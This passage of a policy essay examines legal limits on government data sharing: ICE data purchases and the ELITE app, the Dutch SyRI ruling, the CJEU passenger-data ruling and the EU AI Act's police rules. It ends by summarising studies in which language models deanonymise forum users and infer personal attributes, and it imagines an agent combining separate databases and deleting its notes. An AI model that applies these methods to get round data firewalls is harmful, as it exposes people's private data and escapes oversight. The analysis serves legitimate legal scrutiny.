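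The test suits privacy cases badly, although courts have some reason to wait when a notice only permits disclosures that may never happen. Before a transfer, families can seldom prove what an agency will do with their data, and afterwards a court may be unable to get every copy back, as with the Medicaid file. The states also say the risk is more than hypothetical. In August they added DHS as a defendant in *State of New York v. Administration for Children and Families* and challenged a data transfer from September 2025, according to Gil (2026).

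### Buying data instead of demanding it

An agency usually needs at least a subpoena to get records from a company, and for some data it needs a judge's warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from a phone company. Federal agencies have taken the view that this requirement does not apply to data that any customer can buy. Data brokers collect such data from apps, public registers and other companies. If ICE buys an address from a broker, neither the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure nor section 6103 prevents the purchase, because no other agency discloses anything.

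In September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract to monitor a million people. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*, reports that the aim is to identify "potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize". In its request to the industry, ICE listed court and property records, social media posts, international travel and location data, and suppliers' own proprietary data. More than 50 companies responded, but after ICE changed its requirements it received only one offer.

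ICE began using a similar service before the current administration's deportation campaign. Another contractor, CACI, supplied it from September 2020 to March 2025, also for up to a million people, and ICE committed about $106 million to it. ICE wanted to be able to share the results with partners, including some abroad.

ICE's stated justification is crime prevention. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against misuse, a DHS spokesperson said the department does not comment on sensitive law enforcement methods. The German court's 2023 judgment reserved its strictest threshold for uses such as scoring how dangerous individuals are, and fraud alone would rarely meet that threshold. Continuous monitoring doesn't have to involve such scores, but a service meant to spot crimes before they happen comes close to scoring people in this way.

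In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have closed part of this route by stopping agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The bill was aimed mainly at data from phones and online accounts, so ICE could probably have kept buying court and property records. The Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. No successor appears to have become law as of early December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE’s Capacity for Abuse* (August 2026) still urged Congress to regulate how agencies and companies collect and share personal data. Congress had just greatly increased funding for immigration enforcement.

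### Does automated enforcement escape accountability?

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma argues in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch* (2026) that automated immigration enforcement sidesteps institutional accountability and that nobody can turn it off. Sharma begins with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the secretary of homeland security shut down certain powerful private AI models in an emergency. The comparison is apt because the secretary heads the department that runs ELITE.

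A court order against one data source does not stop ICE from getting the same address from another. Judges have ruled on tax addresses, Medicaid files and aid records in separate cases, under different statutes and with different results. The Supreme Court's broad reading of the 1996 immigration law in the voter-roll case may make the supply of data even harder to control.

The claim about accountability is too strong if it means that institutions have no effect. Chhabria paused the Medicaid transfers, and the public knows about the stray copies because the states' lawsuit forced officials to account for them. *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon* (Rush, 2026) reports that Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered immigration agents in February 2026 to stop arresting anyone without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape. Agents must now assess this for each person, whatever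 the app shows. Because the order restricts the arrest itself, it works as a firewall even if the court never learns where an address came from.

The order in *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* is still narrow. It covers a single state, and the government appealed in April, according to Yoder (2026). Judge Kasubhai criticised the leads from the ELITE app, but his order restricts arrests, not use of the app. The government argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director had already solved the problem by telling agents to document the likelihood of escape in every case. Kasubhai doubted that agents were following the memo in practice.

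The Oregon case also suggests that automation is only part of the problem. An agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Such a target gives officers a reason to act on weak leads from any source, and a more accurate app would not remove that reason.

Sharma's argument is strongest for people ICE maps but does not arrest. Someone in custody can ask a judge to examine how officers chose the building. Anna would have no reason to suspect that her address was in the app, and DHS has published no assessment showing which records could have put it there. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, is suing ICE for documents on its Palantir tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

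## European rulings on Dutch welfare records and air passenger data

The American lawsuits over tax, Medicaid and welfare records mostly concern whether a statute allowed one agency to send data to another. In Europe, people can also challenge an entire data-matching system on human rights grounds. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that searched welfare, tax, housing and other records for signs of fraud, under the European Convention on Human Rights. In June 2022 the EU's highest court let governments keep screening air passengers but restricted which databases they may search and what kind of software they may use.

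### How SyRI produced a risk report

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system) grew out of earlier checks on Dutch welfare recipients. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), officials began a project in 2005 that used water consumption figures to check recipients' living situation in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised the project. SyRI received a statutory basis in 2014.

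The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, education funding, past fines, health insurance status and any duty to take a civic integration course. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

Municipalities, the tax administration, the social insurance agencies, the immigration service and labour inspectors could form an alliance and ask the minister of social affairs to run a search. It worked as follows:

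1. Each agency decided which of its own records the project needed and supplied them to a foundation that processed the data for the minister.
2. The foundation replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and kept a key.
3. Software compared the coded records with a risk model. Each warning sign earned points, with more points for rarer signs, and anyone who reached a preset total became a potential hit.
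4. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to the ministry's inspectorate, where analysts looked for errors and decided who was worth investigating.
5. The minister sent the agencies a risk report on each of these people.

Police and prosecutors could not supply data or request a search, but they could ask for the reports. Each report stayed in a register for two years. Officials did not have to tell people they were named in the register, so people could find out only by asking.

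Suppose Anna Weber lives in Rotterdam and claims a benefit as a person living alone. A payroll record lists her brother at her flat, but the municipal register lists him at another address. The government had given parliament nearly the same example, of people who live together but register at different addresses. The mismatch could give Anna enough points for a risk report. The immigration service could also receive the report if it belonged to the alliance and needed the report for its work.

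The codes were a form of data separation because they let the inspectorate's analysts see only the people the model had flagged, but they did not exempt anyone from the search. Officials started five projects after SyRI became law, including some in neighbourhoods of Rotterdam and Haarlem. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used the system only in "problem districts".

### Why the court stopped SyRI

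Several civil liberties groups sued, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The judges agreed with the government that welfare fraud was a pressing social problem and that the state should use new technology against it. But Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, requires a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on people's privacy.

The government described SyRI as a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts, while the claimants suspected that it used data mining and deep learning. The Hague District Court could not check either account because the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the judges. The court assumed that SyRI did not yet use such methods but took into account that the law allowed them, as the German court later did in the Hessian case.

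Because of the secrecy, people named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves, and outsiders could not check whether the model treated low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The claimants argued that searching only poor districts turns up more irregularities there and so confirms their reputation. This danger was greater because the inspectorate could adjust the model using the results of earlier investigations, all from such districts. The analysts' review did not satisfy the court because their method was also secret.

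The judges also found too little protection for purpose limitation. They considered the stated purposes specific enough, but objected that each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary and that no independent body reviewed the combined search beforehand. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. This part of the ruling matters most for legal firewalls because it means someone has to be responsible for what the combined records reveal.

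The court deprived the SyRI provisions of legal force but left in place section 64 of the same act, which requires agencies in an anti-fraud alliance to share necessary data with each other. It also refused to order the government to publish the model or destroy the data. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls the ruling a pioneering example of resistance to digital welfare systems. That description fits the outcome, but the court objected to a system that nobody could check, not to linking records as such. It suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for a secret model.

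### What Dutch agencies may share now

Parliament has since authorised more data sharing. The Data Processing by Partnerships Act, known by its Dutch initials WGS, took effect on 1 March 2025 and remains in force. It covers four existing partnerships, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes as working in healthcare and security:

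- The Care and Safety Houses handle complex problems that reach beyond criminal justice.
- The Regional Information and Expertise Centres work against organised crime.
- An "infobox" pools information on criminal and unexplained wealth.
- The Financial Expertise Centre brings together bodies concerned with the financial sector.

The WGS is mainly about organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets, so it is not a new version of SyRI. In some ways it goes further. ICTRecht's *What does the Data Processing by Partnerships Act mean for involved organisations?* explains that it also regulates sharing with private parties. The Care and Safety Houses combine care with security, which a firewall would normally keep apart.

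The act does address some of the faults the court found in SyRI. It specifies which information the partners may share and for what purpose, and people receive a notice once the organisations exchange their data, according to Computable. Such a notice would at least let Anna object before an investigator came to her door, though it would help her less if it did not explain why the partners were interested in her.

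The data protection authority opposed several drafts of the act. The FNV and the national council of benefit clients, both parties to the SyRI case, feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS) deel 1* reports that the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, concluded after further changes that the bill largely met its requirements. The Senate passed it in June 2024.

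The act's future scope depends largely on who may join. The government has already added participants to the infobox and the Financial Expertise Centre by decree, after a procedure that involved parliament, according to a notice in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2025). Entirely new partnerships are harder to add. Parliament passed an amendment in the same month as the act, and according to the bill's summary in the Staatscourant (2023), the minister could let a new partnership process data before a statute was in place only in urgent situations.

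### Which databases passengers may be checked against

Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, with the traveller's name, itinerary, contact details, payment details and baggage. A 2016 EU directive requires them to send these records to a passenger information unit in each country concerned. Before a flight arrives or departs, the unit's software checks every passenger for possible links to terrorism or serious crime.

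A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of this law. In case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called the screening "continuous, untargeted and systematic" but upheld the directive by reading it narrowly in light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The directive let units compare bookings with "relevant databases". The judges feared that these could include intelligence files or private companies' data, and let a unit build a detailed profile of people merely because they planned to fly. They therefore allowed comparison only with databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. Officials must use those databases to fight terrorism or serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. If Anna books a flight, the unit may check whether the police are looking for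 her but may not search her housing claim.

The ruling also protects the bookings from other agencies. Belgium had allowed its intelligence services to use them for general monitoring. The CJEU held that the directive's list of purposes is exhaustive, and that governments may not keep passenger data in a single database that officials can also consult for other purposes. In effect, it required data separation, because a shared database creates a risk of misuse even before anyone runs a search. Botta raises a similar objection to the German police's permanent data pools, although the judgment applies only to passenger records.

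After six months, units may keep records only for passengers who show objective signs of a risk. Anyone who wants to look up a passenger later generally needs approval from a court or an independent authority, and the unit cannot approve such requests itself.

### Why the criteria must be fixed in advance

Units also compare bookings with criteria meant to find people the police do not yet know. A criterion might describe an unusual way of booking and paying for a trip. The directive calls these criteria "pre-determined", and the CJEU interpreted the term strictly. The criteria must be specific enough to target people who might reasonably be suspected, and must take account of facts in a passenger's favour. Units have to review them regularly and may not base them, even indirectly, on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions.

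The court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". It also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, officials cannot properly review the result and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court.

Human review is essential because the software is often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, staff who checked the automated hits found that at least five in six of the people flagged were false matches. The court still considered the system suitable, provided the review works, because it had already helped to find dangerous passengers. A unit must check every hit by hand and may pass on a name only if reasonable suspicion remains after the review.

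Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the scope of the ban on self-learning systems is disputed. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only software that rewrites its own rules while in use, so an agency could train a model on past cases, freeze it and have someone approve it. But a frozen model can be just as hard to understand, so the court's concerns about review and legal remedies apply to it equally. The wider reading, which also covers frozen models, is more convincing because officials can hardly show that criteria are specific and non-discriminatory if nobody can identify them.

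The German court was less strict in 2023. It placed self-learning systems towards the upper end of its scale of severity but did not rule them out. The EU ban depends partly on the word "pre-determined" in a directive. The EU legislature could delete that word, though it would still have to respect the Charter's right to an effective remedy. The EU has since banned some forms of crime prediction in its AI Act.

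### How governments responded to the passenger ruling

Governments were at first more concerned about flights within the EU. The court allows a country to screen all of these flights only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, the country may screen only flights on selected routes or at selected airports. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* reports that several national delegations saw "significant disadvantages" in selecting flights and wanted to explore alternatives that might comply with the judgment. In November 2022, members of the European Parliament worried that governments were trying to get around it. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that the European Commission told them the governments wanted to comply.

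Changes to national law have been slow. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued guidance in December 2022 and again in March 2025. Its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) still called on national legislatures to amend their laws "as soon as possible" nearly three years after the ruling, which suggests that many had not finished.

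EU legislators have acted on one point, the selection of flights within the EU. A 2025 regulation on passenger information contains selection criteria that the European Data Protection Board considers consistent with the judgment. The board recommends that countries reassess their selection at least every six months. It also wants clear rules on how much passengers may learn about the screening.

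### Would publishing a model help people evade it?

The Dutch government said it kept SyRI's model secret because citizens could adjust their behaviour if they knew it. The concern is reasonable, since a fraudster who knew the cut-off score and the points for each warning sign could stay just below the cut-off. Smugglers could book their flights differently if they knew which patterns attracted attention.

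The argument is weaker when a sign is closely tied to the wrongdoing itself. If Anna learns that officials compare addresses and therefore reports that her brother lives with her, the state has achieved what it wanted. Concealment is a greater problem with indirect signs, such as how someone pays for a ticket, because a criminal can easily change them. But indirect signs are also more likely to flag innocent people, so they need the most outside scrutiny.

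A judge or an independent auditor can examine a model in confidence without helping anyone to cheat, so the risk of evasion does not justify keeping it from everyone. The Dutch government lost largely because it offered the court neither the model nor another way to check its claims.

The CJEU ruled that authorities may at first withhold the exact criteria from passengers, but must tell them enough about how the criteria and programs work for them to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passengers must also be able to see both, except where state security is at risk.

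Under this compromise, a criminal network could bring a case partly to learn the criteria. Units can limit the damage by revising the criteria regularly, which the court already requires. They would also have to keep every earlier version so that a judge can examine the criteria that applied when the software flagged the passenger.

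## The EU AI Act's rules for police

The EU ruling on air passengers covers only one kind of record. The 2016 Law Enforcement Directive governs when officers may reuse most other police data in the EU. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds rules for the software police run on that data. It bans some uses of AI and sets conditions on others, but it seldom affects whether one agency may send a file to another.

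### Reuse under the Law Enforcement Directive

The directive applies to authorities that prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, and member states had to write it into national law by May 2018. The police must collect data for specified purposes. They may reuse it for another policing purpose if EU or national law authorises this and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. Reuse outside policing also needs legal authorisation, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, then applies.

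This is a weak form of purpose limitation, since each parliament largely decides how much reuse to authorise. The directive has no equivalent of Germany's hypothetical re-collection test, so German police laws must usually meet a stricter test under the German constitution.

The directive is more specific about how the police keep and use records. They must distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and others such as witnesses. They may process biometric data only where strictly necessary. They may not make a decision that seriously harms someone by automated processing alone, unless a law permits it and gives the person a right to human intervention. The record of Anna Weber's statement about the burglary should therefore identify her as a witness, but whether analysis software must leave her out depends on national law.

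### A law about tools

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as the EU amended it in July. The Act generally leaves the directive and the GDPR unchanged. Buying an approved AI system does not give an agency the right to share a file it otherwise could not share, nor does a lawful transfer become unlawful because AI will process the file.

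Much of the Act works like product safety law, with duties for the "providers" who develop AI systems and the "deployers" who use them. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must take account of the original purpose for collecting any personal data they use for training. Unlike a firewall, the Act does not itself forbid them to use the data for a different purpose.

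The Act regulates data use directly in only a few places. One of these provisions allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, for example on ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. In July the EU extended this permission to organisations that use AI systems, which can include police forces. They may use such data only if anonymised or synthetic data would not do, and they must delete it afterwards. They also may not give it to anyone else, which creates a small firewall around the data.

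### Scores, predictions and scraped faces

The ban in Article 5 that comes closest to purpose limitation is the one on social scoring. It covers AI that evaluates people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to harmful treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It also applies if the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

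The ban would very probably apply if a city scored its residents' reliability from school absences, library fines and parking tickets, then moved Anna down the waiting list for a flat because of her low score. But if the welfare office scored her using a payroll record and the civil register, which are both relevant to who lives with her, it could argue that the contexts are related. The Dutch SyRI system would have been a hard case because it could combine records from many areas of life.

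The ban also applies only when a person is given a score. An official who reads Anna's three files and cuts her benefit has not scored her, so only data protection law could prohibit this.

The Act also bans the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. This would rule out software that marked Anna's brother as a likely robber because of his age, nationality and address. But if the police added that his phone had been near two cash machines shortly before they exploded, they could argue that the assessment was no longer based solely on profiling.

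The Act's ban does not cover tools that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act also lists risk assessments that do not rely solely on profiling as high-risk, so the police may use them subject to certain duties. A single relevant fact may therefore be enough to take a tool outside the ban. The German court's 2023 threshold for such scores is stricter, because it applies whatever the score is based on.

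The Act also bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or surveillance cameras. This ban is relevant to the pending German bills that would let federal police forces search the internet for a face. GFF noted that the April drafts included similar powers under asylum law, and argued that the package raised many serious problems under German constitutional law and EU law.

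Police can usually find a face quickly only if someone has already indexed many others. The AI Act bans them from building such an index by scraping facial images indiscriminately. It is less clear whether they may search an index that a foreign company has already built, because the ban covers systems that "create or expand" a database and does not mention systems that only search one.

### Live face recognition, step by step

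The most detailed rules concern real-time remote biometric identification. Cameras capture people's faces, and software compares them with a database and identifies people without significant delay. Short delays still count as real time, so the police cannot avoid the rules by waiting a minute. Article 5 bans this in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, but makes an exception if the police meet these conditions:

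1. **A listed aim.** The police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in one of 16 categories of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The categories include murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime.
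2. **A national law.** The ban remains complete in any country that has not passed a law allowing the exception. Such a law may permit only some of the aims, and the government must notify the European Commission of it within 30 days of its adoption.
3. **An impact assessment.** The police must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it.
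4. **Registration.** They must enter the system in an EU database. In an urgent case they may do this later, but without undue delay.
5. **Prior authorisation.** A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, based on objective evidence or clear indications. The approval must keep the time, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. They may not rely on the match alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

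In a justified emergency, the police may switch the system on before getting authorisation, provided they request it within 24 hours. Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's answer, so a search could be over before anyone rules on it. If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

The police must report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems. The Commission publishes yearly figures on how often each country uses the technology, but people who walked past a camera will probably not learn that it scanned them.

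### Searching recordings afterwards

The Act treats identification from recordings much more leniently.

| Point | Live identification | Later identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted aims | Listed searches, threats and serious crimes | Any criminal offence, a threat of one, or the search for a missing person |
| National law | The ban applies without one | The Act does not require one, but countries may set stricter rules |
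| Authorisation | In advance, except in an emergency | For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person: in advance, or requested within 48 hours |
| Who decides | A judge or an independent authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The police can ask for approval afterwards even when there is no emergency. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Detectives with a picture of a masked man who briefly showed his face beside a cash van could therefore compare it with a photo database at once, but they would have to request authorisation to track him through a week of station recordings.

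This exception weakens the Act's effect on the German bill for criminal investigations, which Brüning criticised for not requiring a judge's approval. The Act will require some form of approval for many biometric searches from December 2027, but an internet search for an unknown suspect's face could often count as an initial identification, which the exception covers.

The Act forbids the police to make untargeted searches of recordings, without any link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person. They must also document each search in the police file. Neither rule limits how long the state may keep the recordings, which is a question for data protection law.

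### Which police systems are high-risk

The Act's third annex lists high-risk systems. For the police, these include remote biometric identification, lie detectors, tools that evaluate evidence, and software that assesses whether someone may offend or become a victim. For migration and border authorities, they include systems that assess asylum applications, estimate the risk a traveller poses, or recognise people. The annex also lists software that decides who qualifies for public benefits.

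Developers must manage the risks of a high-risk system, test it and document how it works. The police must assign trained people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using the system. If there is an imminent threat to life, they may start using a system that has not completed the normal conformity checks, as long as they request permission during or after its use.

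Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools already regularly qualify as high-risk AI. The Act's list of high-risk uses supports this, since it includes AI that profiles people while the police detect, investigate or prosecute crimes. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. A program profiles someone if it combines phone records, car ownership and witness statements to mark them as conspicuous.

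A program that follows fixed rules to link stored records may not count as an AI system under the Act, whose definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output. The clause on profiling mentions the detection, investigation and prosecution of crimes but not their prevention, so a police force could argue that a precautionary analysis falls outside it. Prevention was the purpose of the Hessian power that the German court reviewed in 2023. Software that estimates who might offend would still be high-risk under another entry.

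A developer can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment. The US Department of Homeland Security reasoned similarly about the address extractor in ELITE. The European exemption is stricter, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. An address extractor on its own might qualify for the exemption, but the map of targets it feeds would be much less likely to qualify.

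### The closed register and national security

The EU database of high-risk systems is meant to show the public which ones authorities use. Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a separate section, which contains less information and which only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. Residents therefore can't use the database to find out whether their local police have bought a program that profiles witnesses.

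Keeping even the existence of a system secret is hard to justify, especially since German police forces have publicly discussed their use of Palantir's software for years.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses it. If Germany's domestic intelligence service uses its new powers of data analysis and face matching only for national security, neither the Act's high-risk duties nor its ban on scraping applies.

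A police force could not claim the same exemption for software it also uses against burglars, because the software would no longer be used exclusively for national security. But the intelligence service could use an exempt system to find a name and then pass that name to the police. The German limits on sharing intelligence data would then be the main barrier, because the AI Act has no general rule on how agencies may use each other's results.

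### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties for police were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with a regulation published on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The regulation itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems.

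| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive | In force through national law |
| Bans on social scoring, crime prediction from profiling alone, face scraping and live identification | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for police and migration systems, including the rules on later identification | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
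| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of certain large EU databases, if in use before August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

Pfeffer's classification has little direct effect yet. A police force that introduces an analysis platform before December 2027 can in principle wait until August 2030 to meet the high-risk duties, unless the platform's design changes significantly in the meantime. Authorities therefore have a reason to buy before December 2027.

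The delay also leaves a gap in the rules for live face recognition. Article 5 already requires an impact assessment before police use it, but the article that describes the assessment does not apply until December 2027. The better reading is that police must carry out the assessment now, since the exception to the ban would otherwise lack one of its safeguards.

Supervision of the bans has also been slow. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them. Responsibility is split among several authorities, even within one country. The Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

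### Live face matching by the German Federal Police

Germany's new Federal Police Act shows how a country can use the exception. taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reports that the act allows automatic real-time face recognition in special danger situations, at railway stations and other places for which the Federal Police are responsible. The governing coalition voted for it in July over the opposition's objections. But the bill needed an absolute majority of all members and got it only on the second attempt, on 25 September, according to ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) notes that the Bundestag held that vote without a debate.

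Suppose the police learn that a man plans to stab travellers at Frankfurt's main station this afternoon. Preventing an imminent threat to people's lives is one of the aims on the EU list. The police have already assessed and registered the system, so they ask for approval to look for this man, at this station, until the evening. If there is no time to wait for approval, they switch the system on and send the request within 24 hours.

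Anna's brother crosses the station hall on his way to work. The software compares his face with the suspect's photograph, finds no match, and nobody stops him.

The police might then want to add photographs of everyone who has to leave the country. The same law lets them apply for detention before deportation when they come across such people at a station, so a longer list would be useful to them. The German law's requirement of a special danger should prevent this.

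The AI Act protects the brother less reliably than its many conditions suggest. Living in Germany without a permit is not one of the 16 categories of crime, so the police could not justify the list as a search for criminals. But the ban covers only law enforcement, and a government might argue that deportation is immigration administration. The GDPR's restrictions on biometric data would then apply instead, and a national law can create exceptions to those.

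A false match could also harm him. If the software mistook him for the attacker, officers would stop him, check his papers and find out that he has no residence permit. The AI Act forbids them to rely solely on the match, but by then they would also have the evidence from his papers, and the Act does not require them to ignore what they learned through the mistake.

### Do the exceptions hollow out the bans?

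Critics argue that an exception for emergencies still requires a permanent system. The state has to install cameras, buy the software and maintain a database before any emergency, and a later government then only has to widen the list of permitted uses. To find one person, the system must also scan everyone who walks past. The listed aims leave room for interpretation, since a terrorist threat need only be "foreseeable", and the listed crimes extend well beyond terrorism and murder.

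Defenders of the Act can reply that the final version is stricter than the Commission's first proposal. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the proposal banned manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and certain forms of social scoring and live identification. The final version added bans on scraping faces and on predicting crime based solely on profiling. The study credits EU data protection bodies and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the negotiations.

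Countries may also adopt stricter rules or refuse to allow live recognition. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother Is Analyzing You* (2024) argues that the Act sharpens the constitutional and data protection requirements for police data analysis. On this view, a court could use the Act's documentation and oversight standards when deciding whether a national law is proportionate.

The reply is convincing for live recognition. Police searching for a kidnapped child need a national law, a specific person to look for and a judge's approval, and few of the American data transfers had to meet comparable conditions. The critics' point about permanent systems is still valid, but it applies to almost any emergency power, and requiring approval for each use at least creates a record that a court or regulator can examine.

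The critics have a better case on crime prediction, where the word "solely" leaves most realistic police software outside the ban. They are also right about recordings, because a country that never allows live recognition can still film its stations all day and search the footage that evening for a suspect in a minor theft. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the police to get permission for such a search.

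## Whether data separation can bind a government that has strong AI

Most firewalls apply when a record moves from one authority to another or enters a shared platform. Strong AI makes those transfers less important because it lets a government find links that nobody had time to look for, infer facts it is not allowed to request, and search many systems without merging them, all with fewer people.

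### Linking records without a common number

The American committee of 1973 and the German court in 1983 warned about a universal personal identifier because a shared number made it easy to join files. The IRS script of 2025 still relied on such a number for nine out of ten matches, and without it a stray full stop in an address could prevent a match. Language models can match people without a shared number, using what a text reveals about them.

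Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using the accounts of 338 people on Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names and links, and an AI agent then searched the web for the person. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

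A larger test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Software picked the 100 accounts whose summaries were most similar to each profile, one model chose the best candidate, and a stronger model checked that choice and assigned it a confidence score. At a confidence threshold where 99 percent of the named matches were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the people. An older method, which compared attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1 percent.

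These people had linked their accounts publicly, so they were probably easier to find than someone who wants to hide. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments on films into two profiles, and the system matched only 2.8 percent of users at the same precision. But they also ran their agent on redacted interviews published by Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. The agent apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

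They conclude that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the cost. At $1 to $4 per person, searching for everyone in a country of 80 million would cost $80 million to $320 million. Government files often contain real names and birth dates, which make the task even easier.

### Inferring what the firewall hides

A government may not need the protected record if it can infer the contents from data it is allowed to read. Researchers call this attribute inference. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the basic method, which requires no retraining. Someone gives an existing language model a person's writing, asks for traits such as age, location or gender, and counts how many answers are right.

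*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared six AI models with human participants on invented social media profiles. One model read the text, another examined the pictures, and a third combined their findings to guess 12 personal attributes. The models were significantly more accurate and efficient than the people. Invented profiles may contain clearer clues than real ones, and other AI models graded the answers, so the experiment is better evidence that the models outperform people than that they would be accurate on real files.

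Removing names and places does not solve the problem. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that redaction tools can catch the name of a city but often miss a landmark that identifies the city.

Suppose a firewall prevents the welfare office from reading Anna Weber's witness statement. The office still has her letters. In one she asks why her water bill has doubled, and in another she writes that "we" will be away in August. Using a model, the office infers from the letters that another adult probably lives with her. No other authority has sent the office this information, so a ban on transfers does not apply.

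The German court recognised part of this problem in 2023, when it said purpose limitation alone might not be enough for automated analysis. American privacy law is more vulnerable to it because that law mainly restricts disclosure, and an agency can draw conclusions from its own files without disclosing anything. A legislature could give an inferred fact the same protection as the record it replaces, but this would be hard to enforce because the office could say it investigated Anna because of her water bill rather than the inference.

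If the law lets an authority request a record from behind the firewall once it has specific grounds, a model's guess may supply those grounds. Courts would then have to ask what the guess was based on and how often similar guesses are right.

### Searching separate systems in turn

An AI agent can also combine information from separate databases without merging them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes agents as systems that plan and act on their own to pursue complex goals. An agent with a welfare officer's login could check the civil register, payroll data and vehicle records in turn, report only that Anna probably does not live alone, and then delete its notes.

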